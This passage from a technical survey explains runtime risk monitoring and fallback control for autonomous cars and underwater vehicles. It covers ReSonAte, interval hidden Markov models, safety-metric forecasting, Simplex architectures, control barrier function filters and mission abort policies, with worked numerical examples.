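Many vehicles have no proof to monitor, but their engineers have usually analysed the hazards. ReSonAte, the framework that Hartsell and colleagues tested on a simulated car and a simulated BlueROV2, starts from such an analysis in the form of a bow-tie diagram. The diagram shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and harmful consequences on the right, with barriers between them that can stop the sequence of events.

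For the car, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in its path. The loss of control is approaching either of them too fast, and the consequence is a collision. The learned controller is the barrier against both threats, and automatic emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision. The expected number of collisions per minute is

R = [r₁(1 − b₁) + r₂(1 − b₂)] × (1 − b₃),

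where r₁ and r₂ are how often each threat occurs per minute, b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities that the controller copes with each threat, and b₃ is the probability that emergency braking works.

Monitor outputs and conditions such as rain change these probabilities during the drive. In the simulations, emergency braking worked about 83% of the time in the lightest rain but about 6% of the time in the heaviest, because rain added noise to the radar. If there are two threats a minute and the controller copes with 60% of them, the collision rate is 2 × 0.4 × 0.17, or about 0.14 a minute, in light rain and 0.75 a minute in heavy rain. ReSonAte uses the formula 1 − e^(−Rt) to convert a rate R into the probability of at least one collision in t minutes. For one minute, this gives 13% in light rain and 53% in heavy rain.

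The controller's success probability depends on seven monitor outputs. Six come from detectors that check each of the three cameras for blur and for blocked areas. The seventh comes from an autoencoder that detects unfamiliar images. Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenes to estimate how these outputs relate to success. If n scenes had a given fault and the controller failed in k of them, the estimated probability of success is 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). For example, 22 failures in 40 scenes give 1 − 23/42, or about 45%.

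They estimated the effect of each monitor output separately and then multiplied the effects together. This needs much less data than testing every combination of outputs, since the six yes-or-no detectors alone have 64. However, it treats the outputs as independent evidence. If fog blurs all three cameras, the calculation counts what is largely the same problem three times.

The formula also assumes that barriers fail independently once the monitored conditions are known. This assumption breaks when barriers share a cause of failure that no monitor detects, because the software can't adjust each barrier's probability for it as it can for rain. Suppose the controller fails in 40% of cases and emergency braking in 17%. If they fail independently, both fail in 6.8% of cases, but an undetected power fault that disables cameras and radar together could raise this to as much as 17%. The formula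 would then underestimate the risk, because emergency braking is the backup for the controller.

Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's estimates with actual collisions in 608 simulated drives. They report a strong correlation but give no coefficient. Where the estimated rate was at most one collision a minute, observed collisions rose by about 0.85 for each additional collision estimated. Over all the drives, they rose by only 0.52, because ReSonAte overestimated the highest risks.

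They also compared ReSonAte with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over all the drives. This was a demanding comparison because that average could only be known after the drives. ReSonAte's log-likelihood was still 30.9 higher, which over 608 drives means that it made the observed number of collisions about 5% more probable per drive, on average. If the drives were independent, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest for any single drive.

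Collisions were also extremely common in these simulations. A well-designed vehicle would have far fewer, so engineers would need many more runs to estimate how often its barriers fail. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge this and propose steering the simulations towards rare, dangerous conditions.

For the underwater vehicle, Hartsell and colleagues counted an obstacle within 30 metres as a threat and one within 5 metres as a loss of control. They estimated the probabilities from 350 simulations with obstacles of different sizes and random damage to one thruster. The only published result is the single run with a weakened thruster, and they had not yet compared the estimates with collisions over many underwater runs.

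### Tracking what the vehicle cannot observe

ReSonAte mostly uses current monitor outputs. A hidden Markov model can also use the order in which observations arrive. In this model, the vehicle is always in one of several hidden states, moves between them with certain probabilities, and produces observations that depend on its current state.

For example, a thruster may be healthy or damaged, and the monitor can only observe whether each turn is normal or slow. Suppose 10% of turns are slow with a healthy thruster and 70% with a damaged one. At each step, a healthy thruster has a 2% chance of becoming damaged, and a damaged one stays damaged. The initial probability of damage is 5%.

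The software updates this probability by filtering. It first allows for the chance of new damage, which raises the probability from 5% to 6.9%. If the next turn is slow, the joint probability of that slow turn is 0.069 × 0.7 = 0.048 with a damaged thruster and 0.931 × 0.1 = 0.093 with a healthy one. The new probability of damage is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093), or 34%. A second slow turn raises it to 79%.

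The monitor then calculates the risk. If the chance of a collision in the next minute is 20% with a damaged thruster and 1% with a healthy one, the overall risk starts at about 2% and rises to 7.5% after one slow turn and 16% after two.

This calculation treats the 2% chance of new damage as exact, although engineers would have estimated it from limited data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses an interval hidden Markov model, which gives each such probability a lower and an upper limit. If the chance of new damage is between 0% and 10%, the collision risk after one slow turn is between about 6% and 11%, and the monitor outputs the higher figure.

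Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, this monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the exact model. The ideal monitor can still be wrong in individual cases because its observations are limited.

Their software learns the intervals from simulated runs in which it can see the hidden states. The intervals start very wide and shrink as data accumulate. After each round, the software calculates the lowest and highest possible risk for a sample of observation sequences. Where these differ widely, it collects more simulated runs that pass through similar situations. The intervals converge on the true probabilities if the data are unlimited and the engineers have chosen the right set of states. With a finite number of runs, a true probability may lie outside its interval, in which case the guarantee against underestimating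 risk no longer applies.

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on a game of snakes and ladders, two robots avoiding each other, and an aircraft landing on a runway that ground vehicles cross. They trained each monitor ten times and compared the results with the ideal monitor:

- **Missed detections:** The interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold in all the smaller tests except one, a version of the game with part of the state left out. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal.
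- **Ordinary hidden Markov models:** In a typical robot test, these underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences, though usually only slightly. In a test designed to include very rare states, they sometimes rated high-risk situations as low-risk.
- **Monitors without a model:** Regression and a conformal prediction method were both less accurate. The conformal method was designed for systems without random behaviour, so the comparison was hard on it.
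- **Targeted data collection:** In one robot test, collecting extra data where the estimate was most uncertain gave an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. In one airport test it made little difference.

The method is slower than the alternatives. For one robot model with 2,161 states, each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary hidden Markov model. Twenty milliseconds is still fast enough for a vehicle that updates its status once a second. Model size is a more serious limitation. Learning did not finish within 12 hours on the largest airport model, which had 21,520 states. In the tests on large airport models that did finish, every method's estimates were far from the ideal. A realistic AUV model would need to include position, currents, battery charge and several possible faults, so it could easily be larger than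 the largest airport model.

### Forecasting how close the vehicle is to danger

A monitor can also predict a safety metric, a number that measures how close the vehicle is to breaking a safety requirement. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) applies this to a taxiing aircraft that has to stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The metric is the aircraft's distance from the centreline minus 5 metres, so it is negative while the aircraft meets the requirement.

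The forecasting network receives recent values of the metric, recent outputs of the learned component and fixed information such as cloud cover and time of day. For each future second, it predicts a range of possible metric values and their probabilities. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres from the centreline, so the metric is −2. The median forecast might reach −0.8 within three seconds, while the 99.5th percentile reaches +0.4. A monitor would then raise an alarm if it used the 99.5th percentile, but not if it used the median.

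The method does not need access to the learned component's internals or training data, which a supplier may refuse to share. Sharifi and colleagues contrast this with work by Asaadi and colleagues, who trained a Gaussian process on part of a learned component's training data to estimate the uncertainty of its outputs on a taxiing aircraft. Asaadi and colleagues also measured assurance with a dynamic Bayesian network, which, like a hidden Markov model, represents how uncertain quantities change over time. Ruchkin and colleagues note that such an assurance measure could be one of the monitors in a confidence composition.

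Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated taxi runs and 175 short driving episodes. The most accurate overall was the Temporal Fusion Transformer, with these results for violations in the next three seconds:

| Requirement | Violations caught, median | Correct alarms, median | Violations caught, 99.5th percentile | Correct alarms, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
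| Aircraft within 5 m of centreline | 98.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of lane centre | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because many of the violations were easy to predict. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one and stayed there, so it was already in violation. The four networks were not compared with a simple rule that assumes the current state will continue. The heading results are probably a better guide to how well the networks predict new violations. At the cautious setting, about seven in ten heading alarms were false.

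The test data also came from later parts of the same runs that the networks had trained on, so the experiment shows how well a network forecasts the rest of a familiar run. Accuracy may be lower in a new run.

Sharifi and colleagues predict violations only three seconds ahead, which they chose as the minimum time a person needs to take over a vehicle at 30 miles per hour. A violation predicted within three seconds may be only one second away, and they do not report how early the alarms came. A 12-second horizon generally reduced accuracy. Many AUVs turn and stop slowly, so three seconds of warning would often be too little.

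The Transformer needed only about 2 milliseconds to make a forecast and at most 700 megabytes of graphics memory. But Sharifi and colleagues measured this on a powerful data-centre graphics card, and a small onboard computer would be slower.

A bigger obstacle under water is measuring the safety metric independently. The taxiing network received the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline, which a real aircraft could get from GPS. An AUV usually has to estimate its distance from a pipe with the same sonar and neural network that the monitor is supposed to check. If the network mistakes a ridge in the sand for the pipe, the metric and the forecast will both look normal.

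### Choosing a method and checking for dependence

The four methods output different quantities, so an alarm threshold chosen for one would be meaningless for another. Confidence composition estimates the probability that a proof still applies, and a low value does not necessarily mean an accident is near. ReSonAte estimates a rate of harmful events. The interval model gives a cautious probability of harm within a set time, and the forecasting network gives a range for one measured quantity.

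| Method | Data needed | Evidence of calibration | Effect of shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence composition | A proof, and labelled data for each monitor | Average error of 0.11 for the product in the AUV test | Product too low for joint assumptions, too high for backups |
| ReSonAte | A hazard analysis and simulations of each barrier | Good at low collision rates, too high at high ones | Underestimates risk if a hidden cause disables several barriers |
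| Interval hidden Markov model | A list of states and simulations that record them | Overestimates risk by design | Included only if the list of states represents them |
| Metric forecasting | Many recorded runs and a reliable safety metric | Forecast errors reported, but not how often values exceeded the 99.5th percentile | Learned only if they occur in the training runs |

ReSonAte is probably the easiest starting point for an AUV, because it can reuse an existing hazard analysis and its developers have already applied it to a BlueROV2. Confidence composition is attractive if engineers have proved something useful about the controller. The interval model suits a small, well-understood part of the problem, such as thruster health, where the number of states stays manageable. Forecasting is more promising for surface vessels, which can measure their position with GPS, than for AUVs. All results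 for these methods come from simulations, so it is still unclear how well the estimates would match accident rates at sea.

Whichever method they choose, engineers should measure the dependence between monitors. They can simulate murky water, strong currents or a failing power supply, run all the monitors at once and count how often they fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the dangerous cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same case only 1% of the time. If the simulations show that this happens 8% of the time, the risk estimate should treat the two monitors as little better than one. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate can learn this dependence from joint recordings, but only for the shared causes of failure that engineers thought to simulate.

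## Overriding unsafe commands with fallback controllers and safety filters

When the estimated risk is moderate, a vehicle can slow down or change its plan, but some commands are so dangerous that software has to block them before they reach the motors. Runtime assurance is an architecture that does this by letting an unverified controller, such as a neural network, act only while a monitor determines that a trusted fallback controller could still keep the vehicle safe.

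### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance came from industrial computing. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer in three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

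Their alternative, called Simplex, has these parts:

- The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- The fallback controller is simpler and verified, but performs less well.
- The switching logic decides which controller's command reaches the motors.

The two controllers can give different commands, provided both meet the same safety requirements. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members put bugs into the main controller. According to Sha and colleagues, changes to the software could improve the control but not degrade it.

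Sha (2001) called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha later illustrated it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they can verify and a fast one they cannot. They can use the fast one if a small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

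There is often no way to tell whether a vehicle's steering command is correct, so Sha proposes checking its consequences. Software can safely carry out a command of unknown quality if the fallback controller could still recover afterwards.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. Sha also says engineers using such a design must verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the fallback, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite every fault it is meant to handle.

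### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the vehicle safe. The main controller may act only if every state the vehicle could reach before the next check is also in this set. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, explains why checking only the current state is not enough. A car 3 metres from a wall has not yet hit it, but at 3 metres per second it will hit it in one second.

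Consider a car whose fallback is to brake in a straight line. If its speed is v, its brakes respond after a delay t and then slow it at a rate a, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a).

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes respond and another 22.5 metres before it stops, or 30 metres in total.

Suppose that a stationary obstacle is 31 metres ahead, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the car braked now, it could stop with a metre to spare. By the next check, however, it could be travelling at 15.2 m/s with 29.5 metres left, and it would then need 30.7 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch now. At this speed, it has to switch whenever the obstacle is closer than about 32.2 metres.

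The car also has to be able to stop for obstacles it has not yet seen. If fog reduces the range of reliable sensing to 25 metres, an obstacle could be just beyond that, so the car must be able to stop within 25 metres. This limits its speed to about 13.5 m/s. The car must already be below this speed when the obstacle appears. If it is still doing 15 m/s, it will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even with full braking.

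Damage changes the recoverable set too. If worn brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs 45 metres to stop from 15 m/s. A monitor that still uses the original braking figure will switch too late, so fault diagnosis has to update the switching logic as well as the main controller.

Stopping is more complicated under water. An AUV that moves through the water at 1.5 m/s, takes 2 seconds to react and then slows at 0.1 m/s² needs 17 seconds and about 14 metres to stop relative to the water. If a current of 0.5 m/s is flowing towards a rock, it carries the vehicle almost 9 metres further in that time and keeps carrying it afterwards. The fallback has to hold the vehicle in place against the current or steer it away, and the recoverable set has to account for the drift.

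For most vehicles, no simple formula gives the exact set. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call identifying it a key step in designing the switch. Engineers usually use a smaller set that they can show lies inside the true one, for example through reachability proofs. This is safe, but it makes the monitor override some harmless commands.

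### Returning control to the main controller

If the monitor uses the same boundary for switching in both directions, it may alternate between the controllers many times a second. The fallback brakes the car just enough to make it recoverable, the main controller accelerates again, and the monitor immediately switches back to the fallback. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

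They prevent this with a smaller inner set. Their pendulum's monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index drops below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so the pendulum has to return to within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge.

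An inner set does not help much if the main controller is still faulty, because the controller will drive the vehicle back to the edge. One precaution is to run the main controller without using its output. When Sha and colleagues upgraded software, the new software received live data and calculated commands, but the old software stayed in control until the new output had settled. A vehicle could run its main controller this way after an override, and could stop using it for the rest of the trip after several overrides in a short time.

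After an emergency stop, it may be best to require a person's approval before returning control to the learned controller. This works for a laboratory robot, but an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) out of contact with its ship can't get that approval, so before the dive its designers have to specify the conditions for returning control.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two complete Simplex systems around neural networks. In each, a hypervisor divided one small computer into isolated virtual machines. One ran the network, and the other controlled the motors and ran the monitor and fallback. A crash or cyberattack on the network's side should therefore leave the fallback working.

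| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a pole upright | Drive along a corridor and avoid obstacles |
| Fallback | Standard balancing controller | Speed limits of 1.5 and 1 m/s, then a stop |
| Condition for overriding | Index reaches 1, or the network's output is late | Obstacle within one of three zones |
| Time between checks | 2 ms | 100 ms |
| Return of control | Index below 0.1 | Automatic after a speed limit, by an operator after a stop |

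When someone pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control. The fallback controller restored the balance, and the network then took over again. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so a slightly larger network would probably have missed some deadlines.

The pendulum's monitor also checked only the current state and did not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They omitted it because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and they never saw the omission cause a failure. This may be reasonable for the pendulum, which moves little in 2 milliseconds, but it would be a poor approach for a vehicle with slower checks.

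The rover drove a course about 20 metres long with two turns. In one test, the researchers commanded it to drive towards a wall or obstacle at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it in time. In another, they threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover wobbled along the corridor, but the speed limits took effect near the walls, and it finished the course.

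The attack also exposes a gap in the safety argument. The researchers made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justify this by noting that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. However, that limit is part of the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover still finished that run, but a single run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough.

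### Safety filters

In its two outer zones, the rover's fallback only limits the speed and leaves the steering to the network. This is a simple safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing it.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x). It assigns a number to each state x, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a vehicle whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the condition is

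∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The positive constant α limits how fast h can fall. With α = 1 per second, h can fall by at most 10 per second when it is 10, but by at most 1 per second when it is 1. At the edge of the safe set, where h is 0, it cannot fall at all, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

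minimise ‖u − u_main‖², subject to the condition above and the limits of the motors.

Here u_main is the main controller's command. If it already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

In the braking example, assume for simplicity that the brakes respond instantly. The car is safe if its distance d to the obstacle is at least v²/10, so let h = d − v²/10. The condition then limits the acceleration to 5(αh/v − 1). Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, α is 1, and the main controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s².

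| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 27.5 | 4.2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 35 m | 12.5 | −0.8 m/s² | −0.8 m/s² |
| 25 m | 2.5 | −4.2 m/s² | −4.2 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A Simplex switch would pass the request through unchanged until the car was almost at 22.5 metres and then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. A larger α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt.

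The barrier has to include speed. If h were only the distance to the obstacle, its rate of change would be −v, which the filter could not immediately change by adjusting the acceleration command.

A filter can also fail because no command satisfies every limit. In the braking example, full braking always satisfies the condition, but it is harder to guarantee that such a command exists when a vehicle with weak thrusters faces several obstacles and strong currents. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier planning method, whose allowance for tracking errors can leave its optimisation without a solution during operation. Designers therefore still need a fallback for these cases.

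Barriers can also help determine when to switch to a fallback controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier to prove that the fallback is safe, then automatically derives the switching condition from it with a Taylor expansion, which estimates the barrier's value in the near future from its current value and rates of change. This estimate takes little computing power.

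### Vehicles without an exact model

The barrier condition requires f and g, but engineers rarely know exactly how water drags on a vehicle or how well its tyres grip. They can learn the difference between the model's predictions and the recorded motion, for example with a Gaussian process like the one Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos used for thruster diagnosis. A filter can then add this learned difference to the model and assume the worst error within the stated uncertainty.

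Suppose the car's real acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s². At 35 metres, the filter lowers the allowed acceleration from −0.8 to −1.3 m/s². At 22.5 metres, it would have to command braking at 5.5 m/s², which the car cannot do. So besides adding a margin to the command, the engineers have to recalculate the safe set for braking at 4.5 m/s², which moves its edge from 22.5 to 25 metres.

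The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate. If a current is stronger than any in the training data, the true error may exceed the stated limit, and the filter will allow unsafe commands. An out-of-distribution monitor can help by increasing the margin or triggering the fallback when conditions become unfamiliar.

Engineers can also learn the safe set from labelled simulations, much as Torfah and colleagues proposed for operating limits. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, applies this approach to a simulated aircraft that used a neural network to taxi along a runway. Their software, SYSAI, picked new simulations near the estimated boundary of the safe set, where extra data are most useful. About half the runs met the requirement to stay within 40 feet of the centreline, and starting to the left of the line worked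 better than starting to the right.

These results help to set alarm thresholds, but they don't prove that a fallback can recover. One of the rules raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. This ignores brief errors that the controller will correct, but an aircraft close to the edge of the runway may not have 10 seconds, so the rule could supplement a check of the recoverable set but should not replace it.

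A neural network can also represent a barrier or a recoverable set directly. Training encourages it to meet the safety conditions at sampled states but doesn't check the states between them. Nesti and colleagues advise certifying such a network before using it in a safety monitor. Without certification, the switch depends on another unverified learned component.

A Simplex switch needs no proof that the main controller is stable, because it is designed for a main controller that may issue any command. Most of the verification effort can therefore go into the fallback. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, one earlier method also needs a Lyapunov function for the main controller. Such a function proves stability but is hard to find for learned controllers.

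### When perception misses the obstacle

Switching logic that works correctly can still allow a crash if its input is wrong. If the car's perception network does not detect a parked lorry, the logic applies the correct stopping-distance formula as if the road were clear, and so classifies the car as well inside its recoverable set. Waymo's cars may have had a similar problem when they drove into closed freeway lanes.

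Perception Simplex addresses this by giving the safety software its own obstacle detector. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe the design, which several of them had developed earlier. The detector groups laser measurements by their geometry, without using a neural network. Its developers have worked out that, for detection to be certain, an obstacle at distance x must have a height of at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

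This gives a safe speed. If, for illustration, k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.6 metres tall at 25 metres, so the car in the braking example could travel at up to 13.5 m/s. For an obstacle 0.4 metres tall, the distance falls to 15 metres and the maximum speed to 10 m/s. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the simple detector finds, the car brakes to a stop.

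The simple detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so Perception Simplex may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side. Synergistic Simplex tries to reduce these stops by exchanging information between the learned software and the safety software in both directions:

- **From safety software to learned software:** When the safety software rejects a command, it sends the reason, such as the obstacle's position, and allows the learned software to propose another. If the new command is also unsafe, the car brakes.
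- **From learned software to safety software:** The safety software uses the learned lane detector to judge each obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

Safety standards normally forbid the second kind of exchange, because a fault in the learned software could then disable its safeguard. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the information comes from a function that neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. If a preprocessing step supplied both detectors, for example, a fault in that step could cause errors in both at once.

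They prove that under this condition, the system still protects against a fault in obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails as well, it protects less than Perception Simplex does. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety software. When both faults are present, the probability of an unsafe plan is

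- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without safety software.

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, these are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but it is marginal only if the two faults rarely occur together or f₃ is small.

Errors in the lane and obstacle estimates may well occur together. The tests used TransFuser++, a single driving network that produces both estimates from the same cameras and laser scanner, so glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong. The design meets the formal condition because neither estimate feeds into the other. The proof therefore rules out faults that spread from one estimate to the other, but it does little to rule out faults with a shared cause.

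The main evaluation used 60 runs in the CARLA driving simulator, ten for each system in each of two situations. The researchers made the learned software fail to react to a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes finished, obstacle in nearby lane | Mean time of finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
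| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No system hit the obstacle in the nearby lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither Simplex version finished the route, because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. The increase from one finished route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs.

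These CARLA runs tested only the use of lane information, because TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from the safety software. Bansal and colleagues tested the link that sends those constraints to the planner in the nuPlan simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 routes despite an undetected obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the braking zone. The two links have not yet run together in one vehicle.

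The experiments also assumed clear weather, working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. They therefore show the benefit of using lane information but not the risk of relying on a wrong lane estimate. An independent test should add lane faults and count how often the car fails to brake for an obstacle that Perception Simplex would have stopped for.

An AUV could use the same approach by running a simple detector for strong sonar echoes alongside the neural network. Engineers would have to work out which obstacles the detector is certain to find at each range. This is harder with sonar than with a laser because the strength of an echo depends on the obstacle's material and angle as well as its size.

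### The price of a fallback

Engineers make these designs cautious by underestimating the recoverable set, assuming the worst command from the main controller, and adding a margin for sensor error. Each choice is sensible, but together they can make a vehicle stop so often that its operators switch the monitor off. The loss of performance can be severe, as with Perception Simplex, which finished only one route in ten. Safety filters and replanning recover some of the lost performance, and a better estimate of the recoverable set recovers more without weakening the guarantee. Improving that estimate is better than reducing margins until the false stops disappear.

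Shared sensors are a more serious weakness. The isolation between Nesti and colleagues' virtual machines is strong, but the rover's network and its monitor both steer using the same three laser distances. The camera only detects a marker at the end of the course. If the laser scanner reports open space where there is a wall, either controller will drive the rover into it. Crenshaw notes that a faulty sensor could likewise have toppled an early Simplex pendulum.

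The best remedy is a second sensor, which can be simple. An AUV's fallback could use a pressure sensor for depth and a single-beam echo sounder for the distance ahead, leaving the imaging sonar to the neural network. Where a second sensor is impractical, the software can at least report when its measurements are doubtful. Crenshaw added such reporting to a laboratory fleet of model cars that had been colliding because an overhead vision system sometimes misplaced them. The revised system correctly located and identified the cars at least 99% of the time, and stopped any car whose position was uncertain.

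Some vehicles have no simple safe behaviour to fall back on. Crenshaw states that Simplex is useless for a problem that engineers cannot divide into a minimal set of functions and a more ambitious one. The division worked for an early prototype that imitated a submarine's diving control by moving a small capsule up and down a rod, because the simple controller only had to manage depth. It also works for the Boeing 777, although the fallback has to fly the entire aircraft. That fallback is trustworthy because it has a long service record, which no new AUV has.

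An AUV under ice is a harder case because its fallback has to navigate back to open water. This requires a position estimate, obstacle avoidance and enough energy, so the fallback controller is no longer simple. Engineers can make the task easier by having the vehicle retrace its outward route, which was passable on the way out, though ice may have drifted across it since. The recoverable set depends on remaining charge and distance to open water as well as speed and position, so the switching logic needs mission-level checks to make the vehicle turn back in time.

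## Choosing safe actions that keep the mission achievable

Turning back early enough is one of several ways a vehicle can respond when its operating status worsens. The table lists these responses for an AUV, roughly from least to most disruptive to its mission.

| Response | When it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A fault is unlikely or harmless | Hidden damage gets worse |
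| Slow down | The vehicle needs more time to detect and avoid obstacles | The trip takes longer and may use more energy |
| Reconfigure, such as by reallocating thrust | The vehicle can compensate for a known fault | A wrong diagnosis disables healthy parts |
| Replan | The original route is no longer possible | The new route crosses unfamiliar seabed |
| Wait | The problem will probably pass | The battery drains and the vehicle drifts |
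| Return | The vehicle can still travel reliably | A long trip makes the fault worse |
| Stop or surface | Every other option is more dangerous | The vehicle comes up among ships or under ice |

### When the cautious choice adds risk

An AUV that slows down for safety can run out of energy before it gets home. Suppose its electronics always use 40 watts and its thrusters use 60 watts at a full speed of 1.5 m/s. Thruster power is roughly proportional to the cube of speed, so at half speed the thrusters need only about 7.5 watts. In still water, the vehicle uses about 18 watt-hours per kilometre at either speed. Against a current of 0.5 m/s, it uses about 28 watt-hours per kilometre at full speed and 53 at half speed, because at half speed it advances only 0.25 metres a second. If it has 3 kilometres to go against that current and 120 watt-hours left, it can get home at full speed but not at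 half speed.

Aborting a mission also takes time, and a damaged vehicle can fail on the way back. In *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) analysed a system that can be normal, defective or failed, with sensors that imperfectly distinguish normal from defective. They prove that after a certain point in the mission, aborting is never worthwhile. For example, if a faulty AUV is 20 minutes from its pickup point and 40 minutes from its launch point, finishing the mission halves its remaining travel time. Even before that point, aborting on every confirmed defect is not the best policy. In their simplest model, aborting is best only when the estimated probability of a defect is within a certain range below 100%.

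The most obvious recovery is sometimes dangerous. In *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)*, Robertson and Manghwani (2022) studied a simulated quadcopter that a gust had almost turned upside down. Its built-in controller works only when the quadcopter is upright, but rolling upright requires height that it may not have. Their software also learned to reverse the rotors, stabilise the quadcopter upside down, climb, and roll upright once it was high enough. The software can choose between the two recoveries based on the quadcopter's height. The project ended before they could transfer what the software had learned from a simple simulator to a more realistic one.

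If the vehicle always takes the most cautious action, false alarms can also end many missions early. If false alarms occur at random about once every five hours and each one sends the vehicle to the surface, only about 14% of ten-hour missions will finish.

### Maximising mission value within a risk limit

Low-risk plans may achieve little, while plans with a high payoff may be dangerous, as *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out. One way to resolve this is to set a limit on the probability of failure and then choose the plan with the highest expected payoff among those within the limit. For one decision and one possible fault, the rule is:

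choose the action a with the highest V(a) for which p·L₁(a) + (1 − p)·L₀(a) ≤ Δ.

V(a) is the value of the mission if the vehicle takes action a, and p is the probability of a fault. L₁(a) and L₀(a) are the probabilities of losing the vehicle with and without the fault, and Δ is the risk limit. The following figures are illustrative and use a risk limit of 1%.

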